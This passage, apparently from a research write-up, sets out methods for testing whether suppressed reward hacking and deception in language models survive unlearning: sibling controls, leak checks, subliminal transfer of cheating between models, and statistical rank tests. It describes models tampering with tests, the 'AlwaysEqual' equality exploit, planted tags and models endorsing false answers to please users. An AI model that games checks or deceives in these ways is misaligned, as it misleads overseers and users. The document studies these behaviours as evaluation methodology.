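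Feng and colleagues approached this problem by counting bits. In the attack they examined, a 100-token prompt brought a suppressed model to nearly 55% accuracy on about 1,300 biology questions with four options each. It takes two bits to specify one of four options, so they estimate that the correct answers amount to

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 ≈ 1,430 bits.

The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so each token in the prompt can carry about 15 bits, and 100 tokens can carry about 1,500. The prompt could therefore, in principle, have encoded all the answers the model got right.

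It would need less room than that, because some answers would be right by luck. If a prompt specified the answers to 520 questions and the model guessed the other 780, about 715 answers would be correct, which is 55%. Specifying those 520 answers takes only 1,040 bits.

Even if the prompt had enough capacity to hold the answers, it didn't necessarily contain them. The attackers optimized the prompt on fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to less than 20 bits. If the only other source of information was the suppressed model, any further knowledge in the prompt must have been in that model's weights, and the attack would have succeeded in finding it. However, the attack also steered the suppressed model's internal activity towards that of the original model, which could still give the answers. Information could have leaked from the original model, but we can't determine from the bit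 count whether it did.

To show that prompts can carry knowledge, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorized them, then optimized a prompt on that model using seven questions. The original Llama model, which had not memorized the questions, improved from 39.9% to 53.8% accuracy when the same prompt was put in front of them. This gain may come from a leak from the trained model to the original. But the prompt might also have helped the original model use what it had already learned, or choose among lettered options. Separating these explanations would require a prompt optimized on a model that had never seen the test answers.

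Feng and colleagues recommend that evaluators state an injection budget, a limit on how much information the test itself may add to the model. In the example with 20 held-out tags, each drawn from 64 candidates, the tags together contain 20 × 6 = 120 bits. Eight freely chosen tokens could carry that much, and any useful relearning set is far larger, so a budget based on size is of little use for relearning data. It is more useful for narrow channels. For example, choosing one of 36 runs to report can convey at most log<sub>2</sub>(36), or about 5.2 bits.

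For the relearning data, it matters more whether the writer had any information about the tags to pass on.

### Who should write the relearning data

A model's outputs can carry traces of its training that no search will find. This makes it risky to get examples of cheating the easiest way, which is to ask the original cheating model for them and delete the tags.

Cloud and colleagues reported this effect, called subliminal learning, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes how they told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on those numbers. The student sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal, although the numbers never mentioned cats. One explanation is that the instruction slightly changes all of the teacher's outputs, and a student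 with the same starting weights can imitate those outputs most easily by changing in the same way.

Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Owls* that the effect extends to cheating. They used a chess task that a model can win only by tampering with the game. They adjusted a teacher's internal activity so that it always tried to cheat, then had it write 100,000 number sequences. Students trained on these sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students whose teachers had no adjustment, or a random one, did so in at most 7.3%.

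Arbitrary rules can also leak, at least in part. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. This rule resembles a random pairing between a kind of task and a tag, since a woman's name gives no reason to answer in French.

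In the chess experiment, the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely next tokens, which contain more information than the text alone. In another experiment, where the teacher had learned an arbitrary numerical function, a student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated words learned part of the function. A student trained only on the words learned none of the function's values, but it did learn to answer with four whole numbers, a format the original model produced only 0.1% of the time. If tags behave similarly, ordinary relearning text from the old model would pass on the habit of writing a tag more easily than the tag itself.

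Using a writer from another model family reduces the risk, but the evidence conflicts on whether it eliminates the risk. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that three animal preferences did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Llama model trained on a million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats named the cat in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000. A Qwen model trained on the same sequences did so in 57% to 80% of its answers. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that transfer does not require the two models to share their initial weights, pretraining data, size or architecture. Relearning examples may transfer more than number sequences do, because other studies have found that traits transfer between families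 more readily through natural-language text.

Filtered data can also contain influences that are visible if you look in the right place. A 2025 experiment on reward hacking used coding problems, each with one incorrect test. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if it had to treat individual cases specially, and it cheated in 28% of its answers. They kept only the answers without cheating, checked them by hand, and trained GPT-4o-mini on them without the instruction. It then cheated more on new problems of the same kind than it had before the training.

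The filter judged only the final code, but the training data also included the model's reasoning. Half of the reasoning texts mentioned the tests, and about a third stated an intention to pass them. When the researchers left the instruction in the training prompts, the same answers made the model cheat less. They also trained other OpenAI models on the data. Without the instruction, cheating rose in GPT-4o and fell in two models that had cheated a lot to begin with, but every model cheated more than it did after training with the instruction left in. This suggests the visible reasoning had an effect beyond any hidden signal specific to GPT-4o-mini.

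If the old cheating model wrote the relearning examples, its reasoning might similarly refer to "the usual tag" even after a filter had removed the tag from the code. Giving the same examples to a never-trained model should reveal many such leaks. But it might miss part of a subliminal leak, because the suppressed model is derived directly from the model that wrote the examples and may pick up that model's traits more easily.

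The safest writer is therefore one that never had access to the held-out tags, whether a person, a program that fills in templates, or a model without the original training. Because the tags are random, such a writer's examples can't contain information about them, even if the writer is a model from the same family. The equality trick takes a few lines of code, so a person could write dozens of examples in an afternoon.

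Natural habits need more care, because a writer with no access to the old model may still use the class name AlwaysEqual in the examples, and the model being tested would then learn the name from them. To avoid this, the experimenter can use a program to replace all class names with neutral ones such as Helper1.

### Choosing settings by their held-out results

The last kind of leak can occur even when the relearning data are clean. Relearning involves choices such as the learning rate and when to stop, and an experimenter who makes them by looking at the held-out results will favour runs that did well by luck. Deeb and Roger's search over six learning rates and six passes had this problem because it used the same questions on which they reported accuracy.

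The following estimate of the effect is not from their paper. Suppose a model knows nothing and guesses on 157 questions with four options each. Its expected accuracy is 25%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 157) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. If six measurements vary independently, the highest will on average be 1.27 standard deviations above the mean. Reporting the best of six passes would therefore raise the score to about 29.4%.

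Averaging over two held-out sets, as Deeb and Roger did, makes the result less noisy, but it doesn't remove the increase from selection if both results are already the best of six. Choosing the best of six learning rates by that average would raise a guessing model's score further, to about 31.4%. In practice the increase is smaller, because a model gives many of the same answers after its fourth pass as after its third. A model that only guesses might therefore score around 30%, so selection could explain much of the gap between chance and the untaught model's 31.2%.

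An error of five or six points matters little for the high recovery rates on pretrained facts, but much more for the planted birthdays, where accuracy stayed close to chance after two of the suppression methods.

The same problem affects the comparison of relearning texts in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*. The paper repeated BLUR's experiments, measured recovery after every step and reported the highest score for each text. All the texts for a given benchmark had the same number of steps, which makes the comparison fairer, but each score is still likely to be too high. A text whose scores fluctuate more will also gain more from reporting the highest one.

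Even with random tags, if the experimenter reports the best of 36 independent runs, the chance that a guessing model gets three or more of 20 held-out tags right rises from about 0.4% to about 12%.

Fixing every setting in advance would avoid the problem, but a poor choice could make the test miss a real memory. In the experiment on book titles, for example, extending relearning from 30 to 60 steps halved the success rate. A better remedy is to divide the details into three sets. The experimenter suppresses all the details, relearns the first set, uses the second to choose the learning rate and stopping point, and keeps the third for a single final test. The experimenter should also settle the test prompts and the rule for recognizing a tag before using the third set.

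With 40 kinds of task, the experimenter might use 20 for relearning, 8 for choosing the settings and 12 for the final test. A model that guesses would get three or more of the 12 final tags right less than 0.1% of the time, so the smaller test can still give strong evidence. But if the experimenter sees the final result, changes the learning rate and tries again, those 12 tags have been used to choose settings, and a new final test needs untested tags.

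## Training comparison models that never learned the behaviour

Several of the leak checks depend on giving the relearning data to a model that never learned the behaviour. The simplest choice is the original base model, but it also lacks everything else the suppressed model learned, such as hundreds of steps of programming practice. The experimenter needs several comparison models to find out what each stage of training contributed.

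### What each comparison model isolates

The table describes five comparison models for the coding model in the invented example. A sibling is a model trained separately from the same starting weights. The honest version of the original training uses the same coding tasks, but the equality trick doesn't work on its checkers.

| Comparison model | Original training | Suppression | What it shows after relearning |
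|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | None | None | What relearning alone teaches |
| Honest sibling | Honest version | None | What ordinary practice at the tasks adds |
| Never-trained model | Honest version | Same as the suppressed model | What suppression adds when there is nothing to suppress |
| Cheating model | With the exploit and the tag | None | The ceiling, or how often the detail appears if nothing has suppressed it |
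| Different-signature sibling | With the exploit and another tag | Same as the suppressed model | How often the tag appears in a model that learned everything but that tag |

Suppose that after relearning, the suppressed model names its class AlwaysEqual in 62% of its exploits, compared with 30% for the base model, 45% for the honest sibling and 60% for the never-trained model. Of the 32-percentage-point gap between the suppressed model and the base model, programming practice accounts for 15 points and suppression for another 15, perhaps because the suppression training data mentioned the name. The remaining two points are all that survival of the original behaviour could explain.

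The cheating model needs the relearning too, because the relearning examples can weaken the detail. If those examples contain no tagged comments, the cheating model's tag rate might fall from 95% to 40%. A suppressed model that reaches 35% would then have recovered nearly all that this relearning could restore, even though 35% is far below 95%.

All the models should get the same relearning examples in the same order, with the same learning rate, number of steps and random seeds. Even then, one run per model isn't enough. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) compared two runs of the same model on 300 mathematics problems. Both runs always used the most probable next token and differed only in how the work was divided among processors. Only 5 of the 300 answers matched word for word, and accuracy differed by 5.4 points. The experimenter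 should therefore repeat relearning with several seeds, the same ones for every model.

The clearest published example of a matched comparison uses memorized images rather than behaviour. In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues trained small image classifiers and then made them unlearn 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. They also trained a comparison classifier from the same initial weights without those pictures. After unlearning, accuracy on the 500 pictures was around 50%, about the same as the comparison classifier's. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on only the remaining pictures. With several unlearning methods, accuracy on the 500 pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the comparison classifier stayed at about 50%.

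Let *M*<sub>U</sub> be the unlearned model, *M*<sub>R</sub> the retrained one, and *A*(*M*, *D*) the result of relearning on data *D* from model *M*. Siddiqui and colleagues require that, on the forgotten examples left out of *D*,

accuracy of *A*(*M*<sub>U</sub>, *D*) ≤ accuracy of *A*(*M*<sub>R</sub>, *D*).

The retrained classifier has to go through relearning because its accuracy can rise too. When the relearning data included some of the forgotten aeroplanes, the retrained classifier got better at recognizing the others, so part of the unlearned models' gain in that test may have been new learning.

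The comparison failed when the forgotten pictures were typical aeroplanes. The retrained classifier already recognized nearly all of them, so no difference could appear. A class name that the never-trained model uses in 95% of its exploits would be equally uninformative.

### Siblings with different tags

The never-trained model differs from the suppressed model in more than whether it learned the specific tag. It never learned to cheat, so after a short relearning run it may still cheat too rarely to show which names or tags it tends to use. It also never learned to tag its exploits at all.

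A sibling with a different tag removes these differences. Suppose model A learned the equality trick with "7Q4" and model B learned it with "3M8", both drawn at random. The experimenter suppresses the trick in both and retrains both on the same untagged examples. Survival might then produce these rates among answers that use the trick:

| Model | Writes 7Q4 | Writes 3M8 |
|---|---|---|
| A, planted with 7Q4 | 40% | 1% |
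| B, planted with 3M8 | 1% | 35% |

A general disposition to cheat or to add tags can't explain this pattern, because both models have that disposition. A prior towards "7Q4", or a copy of it left in the relearning data, would raise the tag's rate in both A and B. Each model is the other's control, and the only planned difference between them is a random draw. This design is therefore the strongest of the five for deciding whether a trace of the tag survived.

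The comparison works only if everything after the original training is the same for both models. If each model writes its own relearning examples, A's examples may leak "7Q4" and B's may leak "3M8". The same can happen if each model's suppression data quotes its own tag. Either kind of leak would produce exactly the pattern in the table.

Siblings A and B should share the same randomly drawn tags for the 20 kinds of task in the relearning set and have separate random draws for the other 20. If they had learned different tags for all 40 kinds, relearning examples with A's tags would contradict what B had learned.

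The main drawback is that each sibling needs its own original training and suppression, though the extra run also tests whether a second tag survives. Comparing siblings also leaves some questions open. Both might name their class AlwaysEqual, a habit the experimenter can't assign at random. If both return to cheating quickly, the comparison doesn't show whether a disposition to cheat survived or whether any model would have learned as fast. Answering these questions still requires the never-trained model.

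### Good and poor matches

The easiest way to train a comparison model that never learned to reward hack is to fix the flaws in the environment that make hacking possible. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests. The model could pass by exiting before the tests ran or by writing the expected outputs into its code. They trained their controls in the same environment with all the vulnerabilities patched. The study measured how reward hacking affects other bad behaviour and did not include a recovery test, but its controls would suit one.

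If the experimenter patches an environment's exploits but leaves incorrect tests in place, correct solutions fail and the sibling gets almost no reward to learn from. It would then differ from the cheating model in its programming practice as well as in its cheating. The experimenter should therefore also correct the tests, and check that the sibling's programming improves about as much as the cheating model's.

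Some of Jose and Stastny's models never learned to cheat even in the vulnerable environment. Chance differences in training decided which models these were, and the same differences may have affected other behaviour. Sibling models that the experimenter assigned to the patched environment don't have this problem, so they make better controls.

The researchers did five training runs per condition, or four for models first trained on documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable. After learning to cheat, all four document-trained models scored higher for misaligned behaviour (0.37 to 0.55) than all five models without the documents (0.25 to 0.36). Nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so chance alone would put the four highest scores in the document-trained group about 0.8% of the time. With two runs per group, there are only six possible splits, so chance alone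 would produce a perfect separation in the predicted direction one time in six.

EleutherAI used much more poorly matched controls when it tried to predict which models would learn to exploit coding problems. It trained one control on ordinary benchmark data and another on data meant to make the model misaligned. EleutherAI concedes that the control data differed from the exploit examples in style, format and content. The misaligned control also seemed to refuse more questions.

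In a recovery test, controls like these would make it look far too likely that the behaviour had survived. A model trained on general questions might fail to write a cheating class after relearning simply because it was less used to the task. A closer control would have been trained on the same coding problems, with the same hints about the checker, but with honest solutions.

### When clean models already show the behaviour

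An ongoing research project from 2026 shows how much the result can depend on the baseline. The researchers fine-tuned models on multiple-choice exam questions whose prompts contained a cue pointing to one answer. In two versions, both simple forms of reward hacking, the cue was a code snippet or metadata that revealed the answer a grader would accept. In the third, the cue was a recommendation from an invented authority. The planted models learned to follow the cue, and the researchers then tried five kinds of training to stop them.

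Before planting, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B chose the cued answer in 13% to 25% of cases with the two grader-type cues. GPT-OSS-20B chose it in 91.5% of cases with the code cue and 88.5% with the metadata cue. Planting raised the small models to 100%, but it added only 7 to 10.5 points to GPT-OSS-20B, whose rates had less room to increase.

Training on pairs of better and worse answers reduced GPT-OSS-20B's use of the metadata cue from 99% to 31%. Another round of such training, which was supposed to be harmless, raised it to 90.5%. A return to the model's old prior explains this rise just as well as survival of the planted behaviour does, because the model had followed the cue 88.5% of the time before the behaviour was planted. Without that baseline, a reader would probably conclude that the planted behaviour had survived.

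The researchers had more success with supervised cleanup, in which they fine-tuned the planted models on the correct answers. In their control experiment, the cleaned models followed the three cues in 26% to 34% of cases, compared with 33% to 44% for clean models. They call these rates statistically indistinguishable and conclude that cleanup had erased the behaviour.

This experiment presumably used Qwen3-4B, since the cleaned models' figures mostly match those given elsewhere for that model. But Qwen3-4B's rates before planting are 19.3% for the code cue and 13.3% for the metadata cue in one table, and 33% and 40% in the control experiment. The researchers don't explain the difference. They may have used different questions or prompts, which can change the rates a lot. After supervised cleanup, for example, the two small models followed the cues in about 20% of cases on average in the main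 results, but in 47% on held-out questions. If the lower baselines apply, the cleaned Qwen model follows the grader-type cues about twice as often as it did before planting.

The rates also include answers that the cue didn't influence. With four options, a model that guesses at random chooses the cued answer 25% of the time. If the cue points to a wrong answer, a model that ignores it and gets 70% of the questions right, with its mistakes spread evenly across the three wrong options, chooses the cued answer 10% of the time. A rate of 26% could come from a model that cheats occasionally or from one that guesses. Asking each question with and without the cue would distinguish the two.

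Even with a reliable baseline, equal rates wouldn't show that the behaviour had been erased. The cleaned models' rate for the authority cue is 29.4%, plus or minus 13.5 points. If 13.5 points is the standard deviation of three runs, the true average could be anywhere from 0% to about 63%. Supervised cleanup also does more than undo planting. It cut GPT-OSS-20B's use of the code cue to 9.5%, far below the 91.5% it had started with. If cleanup teaches models to ignore cues in general, a planted model could match a clean model's rate while keeping a trace of the planting. In Huang and colleagues' experiment on harmful advice, models with equal rates of bad answers still relearned at different speeds.

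The control experiment also included clean models that had gone through ordinary fine-tuning. These followed the cues in 28% to 30% of cases, closer to the cleaned models' 26% to 34% than the untouched models were. But ordinary fine-tuning was not the same as the cleanup, and in the project's later stage the models received only supposedly harmless training. To test for erasure, the researchers would have to put clean models through the same cleanup and then retrain both groups on a few examples of following the cue.

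Giving two siblings the same suppression training may not change them equally. In the project, reward-based cleanup often failed completely because this kind of training depends on differences in reward among several answers to the same question. A planted model that always chose the cued answer got the same reward every time, so its weights didn't change. A clean sibling with more varied answers would have changed under the same procedure. The experimenter can avoid this problem by suppressing the behaviour with a fixed set of demonstrations. If the test requires reward training, the experimenter should report how many training steps changed each model.

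### Using the original model as its own control

Some behaviours develop during a model's ordinary training, so the experimenter can't produce a comparison model without the behaviour by leaving out one stage. Tang and Khanna had this problem with deception, which they studied in two 32-billion-parameter models, QwQ and a version of DeepSeek-R1. They used a system prompt to tell the model to keep the user happy by agreeing, and the user then suggested a wrong answer to a factual question. The models often endorsed the wrong answer, even when they gave the right one without this pressure.

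To remove the behaviour, Tang and Khanna trained each model to give the same answer under pressure as it had given without pressure. On held-out questions, the rate of giving in fell from 71.1% to 1.1% in QwQ and from 63.1% to 4.9% in R1. Ten relearning steps, each on one deceptive answer, raised the rates to 65.2% and 82.5% respectively. When the training had also taught the models to acknowledge the pressure in their reasoning, the same ten steps raised the rates to 59.3% and 78.6%.

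As a control, Tang and Khanna gave the same ten examples to the original QwQ and R1 and looked at the questions on which those models had not previously given in. QwQ now gave in on 44% of them, and R1 on 31%. They conclude that relearning restores deception far more readily than it creates it.

But the control used only questions that the original model had resisted, while the rates for the suppressed models cover all the test questions, and the original model had given in on most of those. The suppressed models could therefore score higher just because their questions were easier.

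Another bias makes the control's rates too high. The model counted as giving in on a question if any of three sampled answers endorsed the false claim, so the result can change from one sampling to the next without any training. R1's percentages fit a test of 103 questions, of which the original model gave in on 67 and resisted 36. After the ten steps, it gave in on 11 of those 36 (31%) but on only 68 questions in total, so it must have stopped giving in on 10 of the original 67. The ten examples may have had almost no effect on R1, and much of the 31% may be noise.

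The same counts allow a fairer comparison. After relearning, the suppressed R1 gave in on 85 of the 103 questions. Even if these included all 67 that the original model had given in on, the other 18 must come from the 36 it had resisted. The suppressed R1 therefore gave in on at least 50% of those 36, compared with 31% for the original model on the same questions. Easier questions don't fully explain the difference in R1. For QwQ, the calculation gives no useful lower limit.

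That still doesn't establish a memory of deception on those 36 questions, because the original model had not answered them deceptively, so there was no deception to restore. More likely, the same ten steps changed the suppressed model more than the original. The training answers were the original model's own, so it already gave them fairly high probability and had little to learn from them. Suppression had made those answers improbable, which would make each training step larger.

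Tang and Khanna also retrained the models on honest answers to related questions. After 100 steps, deception rates were still only 2.2% for QwQ and 5.8% for R1. The deception therefore returned because of the deceptive examples, not further training in general. Any recovery test could include a similar control by retraining a copy of the suppressed model on honest solutions to the same coding tasks.

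### Objections to the comparison models

One objection is that a model isn't truly "never-trained" if its pretraining data describe the exploit. After Jose and Stastny trained models on about 56,000 invented texts about reward hacking, nearly all of the models were cheating within 10 to 15 further training steps, sooner and more reliably than models without the documents. A base model whose pretraining data include enough about AlwaysEqual might also learn the trick unusually fast.

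The comparison remains valid if both siblings start from the same base model, because both were then pretrained on the same texts. The difference between them measures what the original exploit training added beyond pretraining. However, the test is less sensitive when the prior is high, as with GPT-OSS-20B and the metadata cue, because a surviving trace can then produce only a small difference. Using a tag drawn after pretraining avoids most of this problem.

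Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, object to using retrained models as the standard because such a model can still produce the unwanted output. They asked an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures for SpongeBob SquarePants, and it drew the character. They also retrained an image classifier without some of its pictures, and its accuracy on those pictures fell from 84% to 33%. But when it gave a set of possible labels, chosen to include the right one about 95% of the time, the set included the right label almost as often as before. They argue that developers should instead guarantee limits on how often a model produces harmful output, whatever its training data.

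This is a good argument if the aim is to prevent harm. A company whose model draws SpongeBob has the same copyright problem whether or not the character was in the training data. But a recovery test is meant to determine where a detail came from, so the experimenter needs the retrained model's output. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, make the same distinction for deleted data. If the remaining data also contain a fact, both a retrained model and a correctly unlearned one should be able to reproduce it. They recommend recovery tests that compare the unlearned model with a retrained reference.

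The classifier result affects the choice of measure, because one measure showed a large difference between the original and retrained models while the other showed almost none. Similarly, an experimenter who counts any class name containing "equal" might find no difference between two sibling models, even though only one of them writes the exact name AlwaysEqual.

The most practical objection, raised by Alkhatib and colleagues, is that retraining a very large model is often unaffordable and developers may no longer have all of the original training data. Yoon and colleagues reply that evaluators can use a substitute if they state what it does and doesn't approximate. They suggest repeating only the training stage that introduced the data, using a copy of the model saved before that stage, or running the full comparison on a smaller model.

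Repeating a single stage works well for studying reward hacking, because models usually learn exploits during reward training. A developer who saved a checkpoint just before introducing the vulnerable environment could train the honest sibling from there, without repeating pretraining. The sibling would still need all the later training, which can take a lot of compute if the developer discovered the exploit late.

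Using the saved copy without further training takes very little compute, since it needs only the relearning run. It is a good way to find copies of the tag in the relearning data. But the saved copy lacks the later practice and suppression, so the comparison can't rule out that these made the suppressed model relearn faster. Beigi and colleagues' comparison has this weakness.

A smaller model is the riskiest substitute for estimating a prior rate. In the project on planted cues, either small model would have given a badly wrong estimate of GPT-OSS-20B's prior. Size may not be the cause, though, because the models came from different developers.

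If one model has several random signatures, part of the test doesn't require a trained sibling. For each held-out tag, the 63 candidates that were not drawn serve as controls inside the same model. If the suppressed model writes the right tag for 10 of 20 held-out kinds of task, when guessing would average 0.3, no plausible prior explains the result. The experimenter can use the saved copy to check the relearning data for leaks, much as Deeb and Roger used the untaught model that scored 31.2% on held-out birthdays.

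This combination requires one original training run, one suppression run and a few short relearning runs. It can't detect a leak that occurred during suppression, because the saved copy never went through that stage, so the experimenter has to check the suppression data separately. It also works only if someone planted a signature in the cheating beforehand. If a developer discovers that a commercial model has learned to cheat on its own, the experimenter can test only natural habits, and estimating their prior rates properly requires a sibling.

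## Calculating the result and deciding what it shows

After the runs, the experimenter has to decide how strongly each count supports survival. A tag that appears in fewer than a third of the exploits can be close to decisive, even if a class name that appears in most of them is almost worthless as evidence.

### From counts to a verdict

The table compares the running example's coding model after relearning with a never-trained sibling that had the same relearning. The relearning examples contained neither the class name AlwaysEqual nor the tag. The experimenter sampled answers until each model had used the equality trick 100 times. All the figures are invented.

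| | Suppressed model | Never-trained sibling |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 125 | 500 |
| Exploits | 100 | 100 |
| Exploits with the class name AlwaysEqual | 62 | 55 |
| Exploits with the tag 7Q4 | 30 | 0 |

The class name is 7 percentage points more common in the suppressed model. The standard error of that gap is

√(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.55 × 0.45 / 100) ≈ 0.07,

or 7 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anything from −7 to +21 points. The name may owe nothing to the original training, or a surviving trace may have raised its rate by 20 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 7 points, the experimenter would need about 770 exploits from each model.

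The tag is much more informative. The sibling produced no tags in 100 exploits, which puts an upper bound of about 3% on its rate. The suppressed model's 30 in 100 is compatible with rates from 21% to 40%, and the lowest of these is about seven times the sibling's upper bound.

We can compare the two details by measuring how much better two different rates fit the counts than one shared rate does. For the class name, the best-fitting pair of rates makes the counts only 1.7 times as likely as a shared rate does. For the tag, it makes them about 15 billion times as likely.

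The tag is strong evidence because the sibling never wrote it. If the sibling had written it in 23 exploits, the gap would again be 7 points and would again mean little. The experimenter could expect a rate near zero before running anything, because a random draw rarely picks a tag that the model favours. The experimenter had to measure the sibling's rate for the class name to learn that it was 55%.

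In this example, we can conclude that the suppressed model contained information about the tag before relearning. The sibling went through the same suppression and relearning, so neither stage is likely to have supplied the tag. The class name may also have survived, but its counts are not evidence for or against this.

### Overall rates and rates given an exploit

The suppressed model took 125 attempts to produce its 100 exploits and the sibling took 500, so they cheat on 80% and 20% of attempts. The class name appears in 50% of all the suppressed model's attempts and 11% of the sibling's, and the tag appears in 24% of the suppressed model's and none of the sibling's. The experimenter should report both these overall rates and the rates among exploits, because the first describe how often the model does something unwanted and the second describe whether it cheats in the old way.

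In the arithmetic-puzzle study by Khalifa and colleagues, sampling changed how often a model cheated but hardly changed its method, so one number is not enough to describe the result. The model, which was trained on demonstrations and then by reward, cheated on 96.3% of puzzles when it always wrote its most probable next token and on 85.0% when it sampled more freely. It modified the test file in 100% of its cheating answers in the first case and 99.96% in the second.

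The choice of denominator can also mislead. On ordinary programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues counted cheating only among solutions that passed the visible tests, arguing that a model too weak to pass any test would otherwise appear honest. That is a good reason, but this denominator makes the rate depend on how many tasks the model solves honestly. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 10, which gives a rate of 17% among passing solutions. If suppression damages its programming ability so that it solves only 10 honestly and still cheats on 10, the rate rises to 50%, even though the model cheats on 10% of all tasks in both cases.

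A person or program also has to decide which answers are exploits. The researchers used a small language model, GPT-5-nano, as the judge on these problems, and its labels agreed with human labels in 75% to 97% of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. Labeling errors can create a false gap even if the judge treats both models alike. In the invented example, suppose the judge wrongly flags 5% of honest answers as exploits. The suppressed model gave 25 honest answers, so it gains about one false exploit, while the sibling gave 400 and gains 20. These false exploits don't contain the class, so they lower the measured name rates to 61% and 46%, and the gap grows from 7 points to 15. For the equality trick, a program can avoid these errors by testing whether the returned object equals everything.

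### Why training runs are the units

The standard error of 7 points assumes that the 100 exploits from each model are independent evidence. They are evidence about two particular sets of weights, but the experimenter usually wants to know the effect of a kind of training. Two models that went through the same training can differ by chance, and sampling more answers from them doesn't reduce that difference.

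Suppose that identical training runs produce class-name rates with a standard deviation of 10 points. With one run of each kind, the standard error of the gap is

√(7² + 10² + 10²) ≈ 16 points.

Collecting 1,000 exploits from each model instead of 100 lowers it only to 14. Training five models of each kind and taking 20 exploits from each, which keeps the total at 100 per kind, lowers it to about 9.

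*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025), a study of memorized email addresses, includes a check for chance variation between training runs. The researchers removed some addresses from the training data, retrained the model, and could then extract other addresses that the original model had not revealed. Two runs can differ even with the same data order, starting weights and settings, because calculations on graphics processors aren't exactly repeatable. So the researchers also trained five new models to see how much the extracted addresses varied by chance, and concluded that chance did not explain the additional addresses. They suspect that the original model was already close to memorizing them. A natural habit could also be close to appearing, and so show up in one run but not in the next.

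Repeating only the relearning takes less compute, but it shows only how much relearning varies. Another run of the original training or the suppression might have left a stronger or weaker trace. *DecisionUnlearn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning classes of decisions, ran relearning on each model with three sizes of relearning set and two random seeds. It warns that these six settings are not six independent replications of training, because all of them start from the same trained model.

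The benchmark also summarizes each relearning run by averaging the probability of the correct answer after 0, 1, 5, 10 and 25 updates, with each measurement weighted by the time it represents. Unlike reporting the best checkpoint, this doesn't favour runs with a lucky peak.

The number of runs a recovery test needs depends on the claim. One model is enough to show that this particular model kept its tag, because the chance of a false positive comes from the random draw. Showing that a suppression method generally leaves tags in place requires repeating both the original training and the suppression, with a new draw each time. If the tag survives in three runs out of three, the true survival rate could still be as low as 37%.

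### The exact rank test

When a trace is too weak for the model to write the tag, the experimenter can still rank the tag among all 64 candidates, as in the calculation of exposure. If the model has no information about the draw, the tag is equally likely to have any rank, so

*P*(rank ≤ *k*) = *k* / 64.

A single tag therefore ranks first with probability 1/64, or 1.6%. That is suggestive, but an experimenter who tested 64 models without any memory would expect to see it once. If three tags from separate draws all rank first, the probability is

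(1/64)³ = 1/262,144,

or about 4 in a million.

The test also works with imperfect results. Suppose the three tags rank first, third and sixth. The chance that all three would rank sixth or better is (6/64)³, or about 0.08%. This figure is valid only if the experimenter decided beforehand to judge the set by its worst rank.

The three tags can belong to three kinds of task in the same model. Jagielski cautions that statistical bounds based on exposure often assume that a model's scores for different strings are independent, which may be false. The rank test doesn't need that assumption, because its randomness comes entirely from the draws. Each separate uniform draw has a 1/64 chance of landing on any given position, however the model orders the candidates.

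It does rest on several other assumptions:

- The experimenter fixed the pool before the draw and gave every candidate the same chance.
- Each tag had its own draw from the whole pool.
- The experimenter chose the prompt, the checkpoint and the scoring rule without looking at the ranks.
- If several candidates have the same score, the tag takes the lowest of the tied places.
- No information about the draw reached the model after suppression.

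Jagielski also recommends calibration, which adjusts each score for how likely the string would be anyway. Suppose the relearned model gives "4X4" a probability of 20% and the planted tag "7Q4" 15%, while the never-trained sibling gives them 20% and 0.5%. By raw probability, "4X4" ranks above the tag. Dividing each probability by the sibling's gives 1 for "4X4" and 30 for "7Q4", so the tag now ranks higher. The chance calculation stays exact because the sibling never had access to the tag, so its probabilities can't depend on which tag was drawn either.

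The last assumption in the list is the one most likely to fail, and adding more tags doesn't protect against it. Suppose that before the test the experimenter gives survival a probability of 50%, an unnoticed leak 5%, and neither of these 45%. Three tags then all rank first, which would happen 80% of the time under survival, always under the leak, and 4 times in a million otherwise. Survival now has a probability of

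(0.50 × 0.80) / (0.50 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 1) ≈ 89%,

and nearly all of the remaining 11% belongs to the leak. Chance is already out of the running, so even ten tags in first place would not reduce the leak's share. A check that lowers the prior probability of a leak from 5% to 0.5% would raise the figure for survival to about 99%.

### Correcting the recovery rate for its floor

Deeb and Roger calculate the recovery rate for facts by dividing the suppressed model's accuracy by the original model's, both measured after retraining. The rate doesn't fall to zero when the facts are gone, because a model can get some questions right without having stored the facts.

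Suppose that after the same retraining the original model scores 95%, the suppressed model 50% and an untaught control 31%. The uncorrected rate is 50/95, or 53%, which sounds as if half of the knowledge had come back. The corrected rate subtracts the control's score from both of the others:

(50 − 31) / (95 − 31) = 19/64 ≈ 30%.

The result is 0% when the suppressed model does no better than the control and 100% when it matches the original. With 157 questions per model, the 95% interval is wide, from about 15% to 44%.

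If suppression had removed everything in this example, the suppressed model would also score 31%, and the uncorrected rate would be 31/95, or 33%. The rates below 35% for the planted birthdays are therefore about what complete removal would give if the original model scored near 95%.

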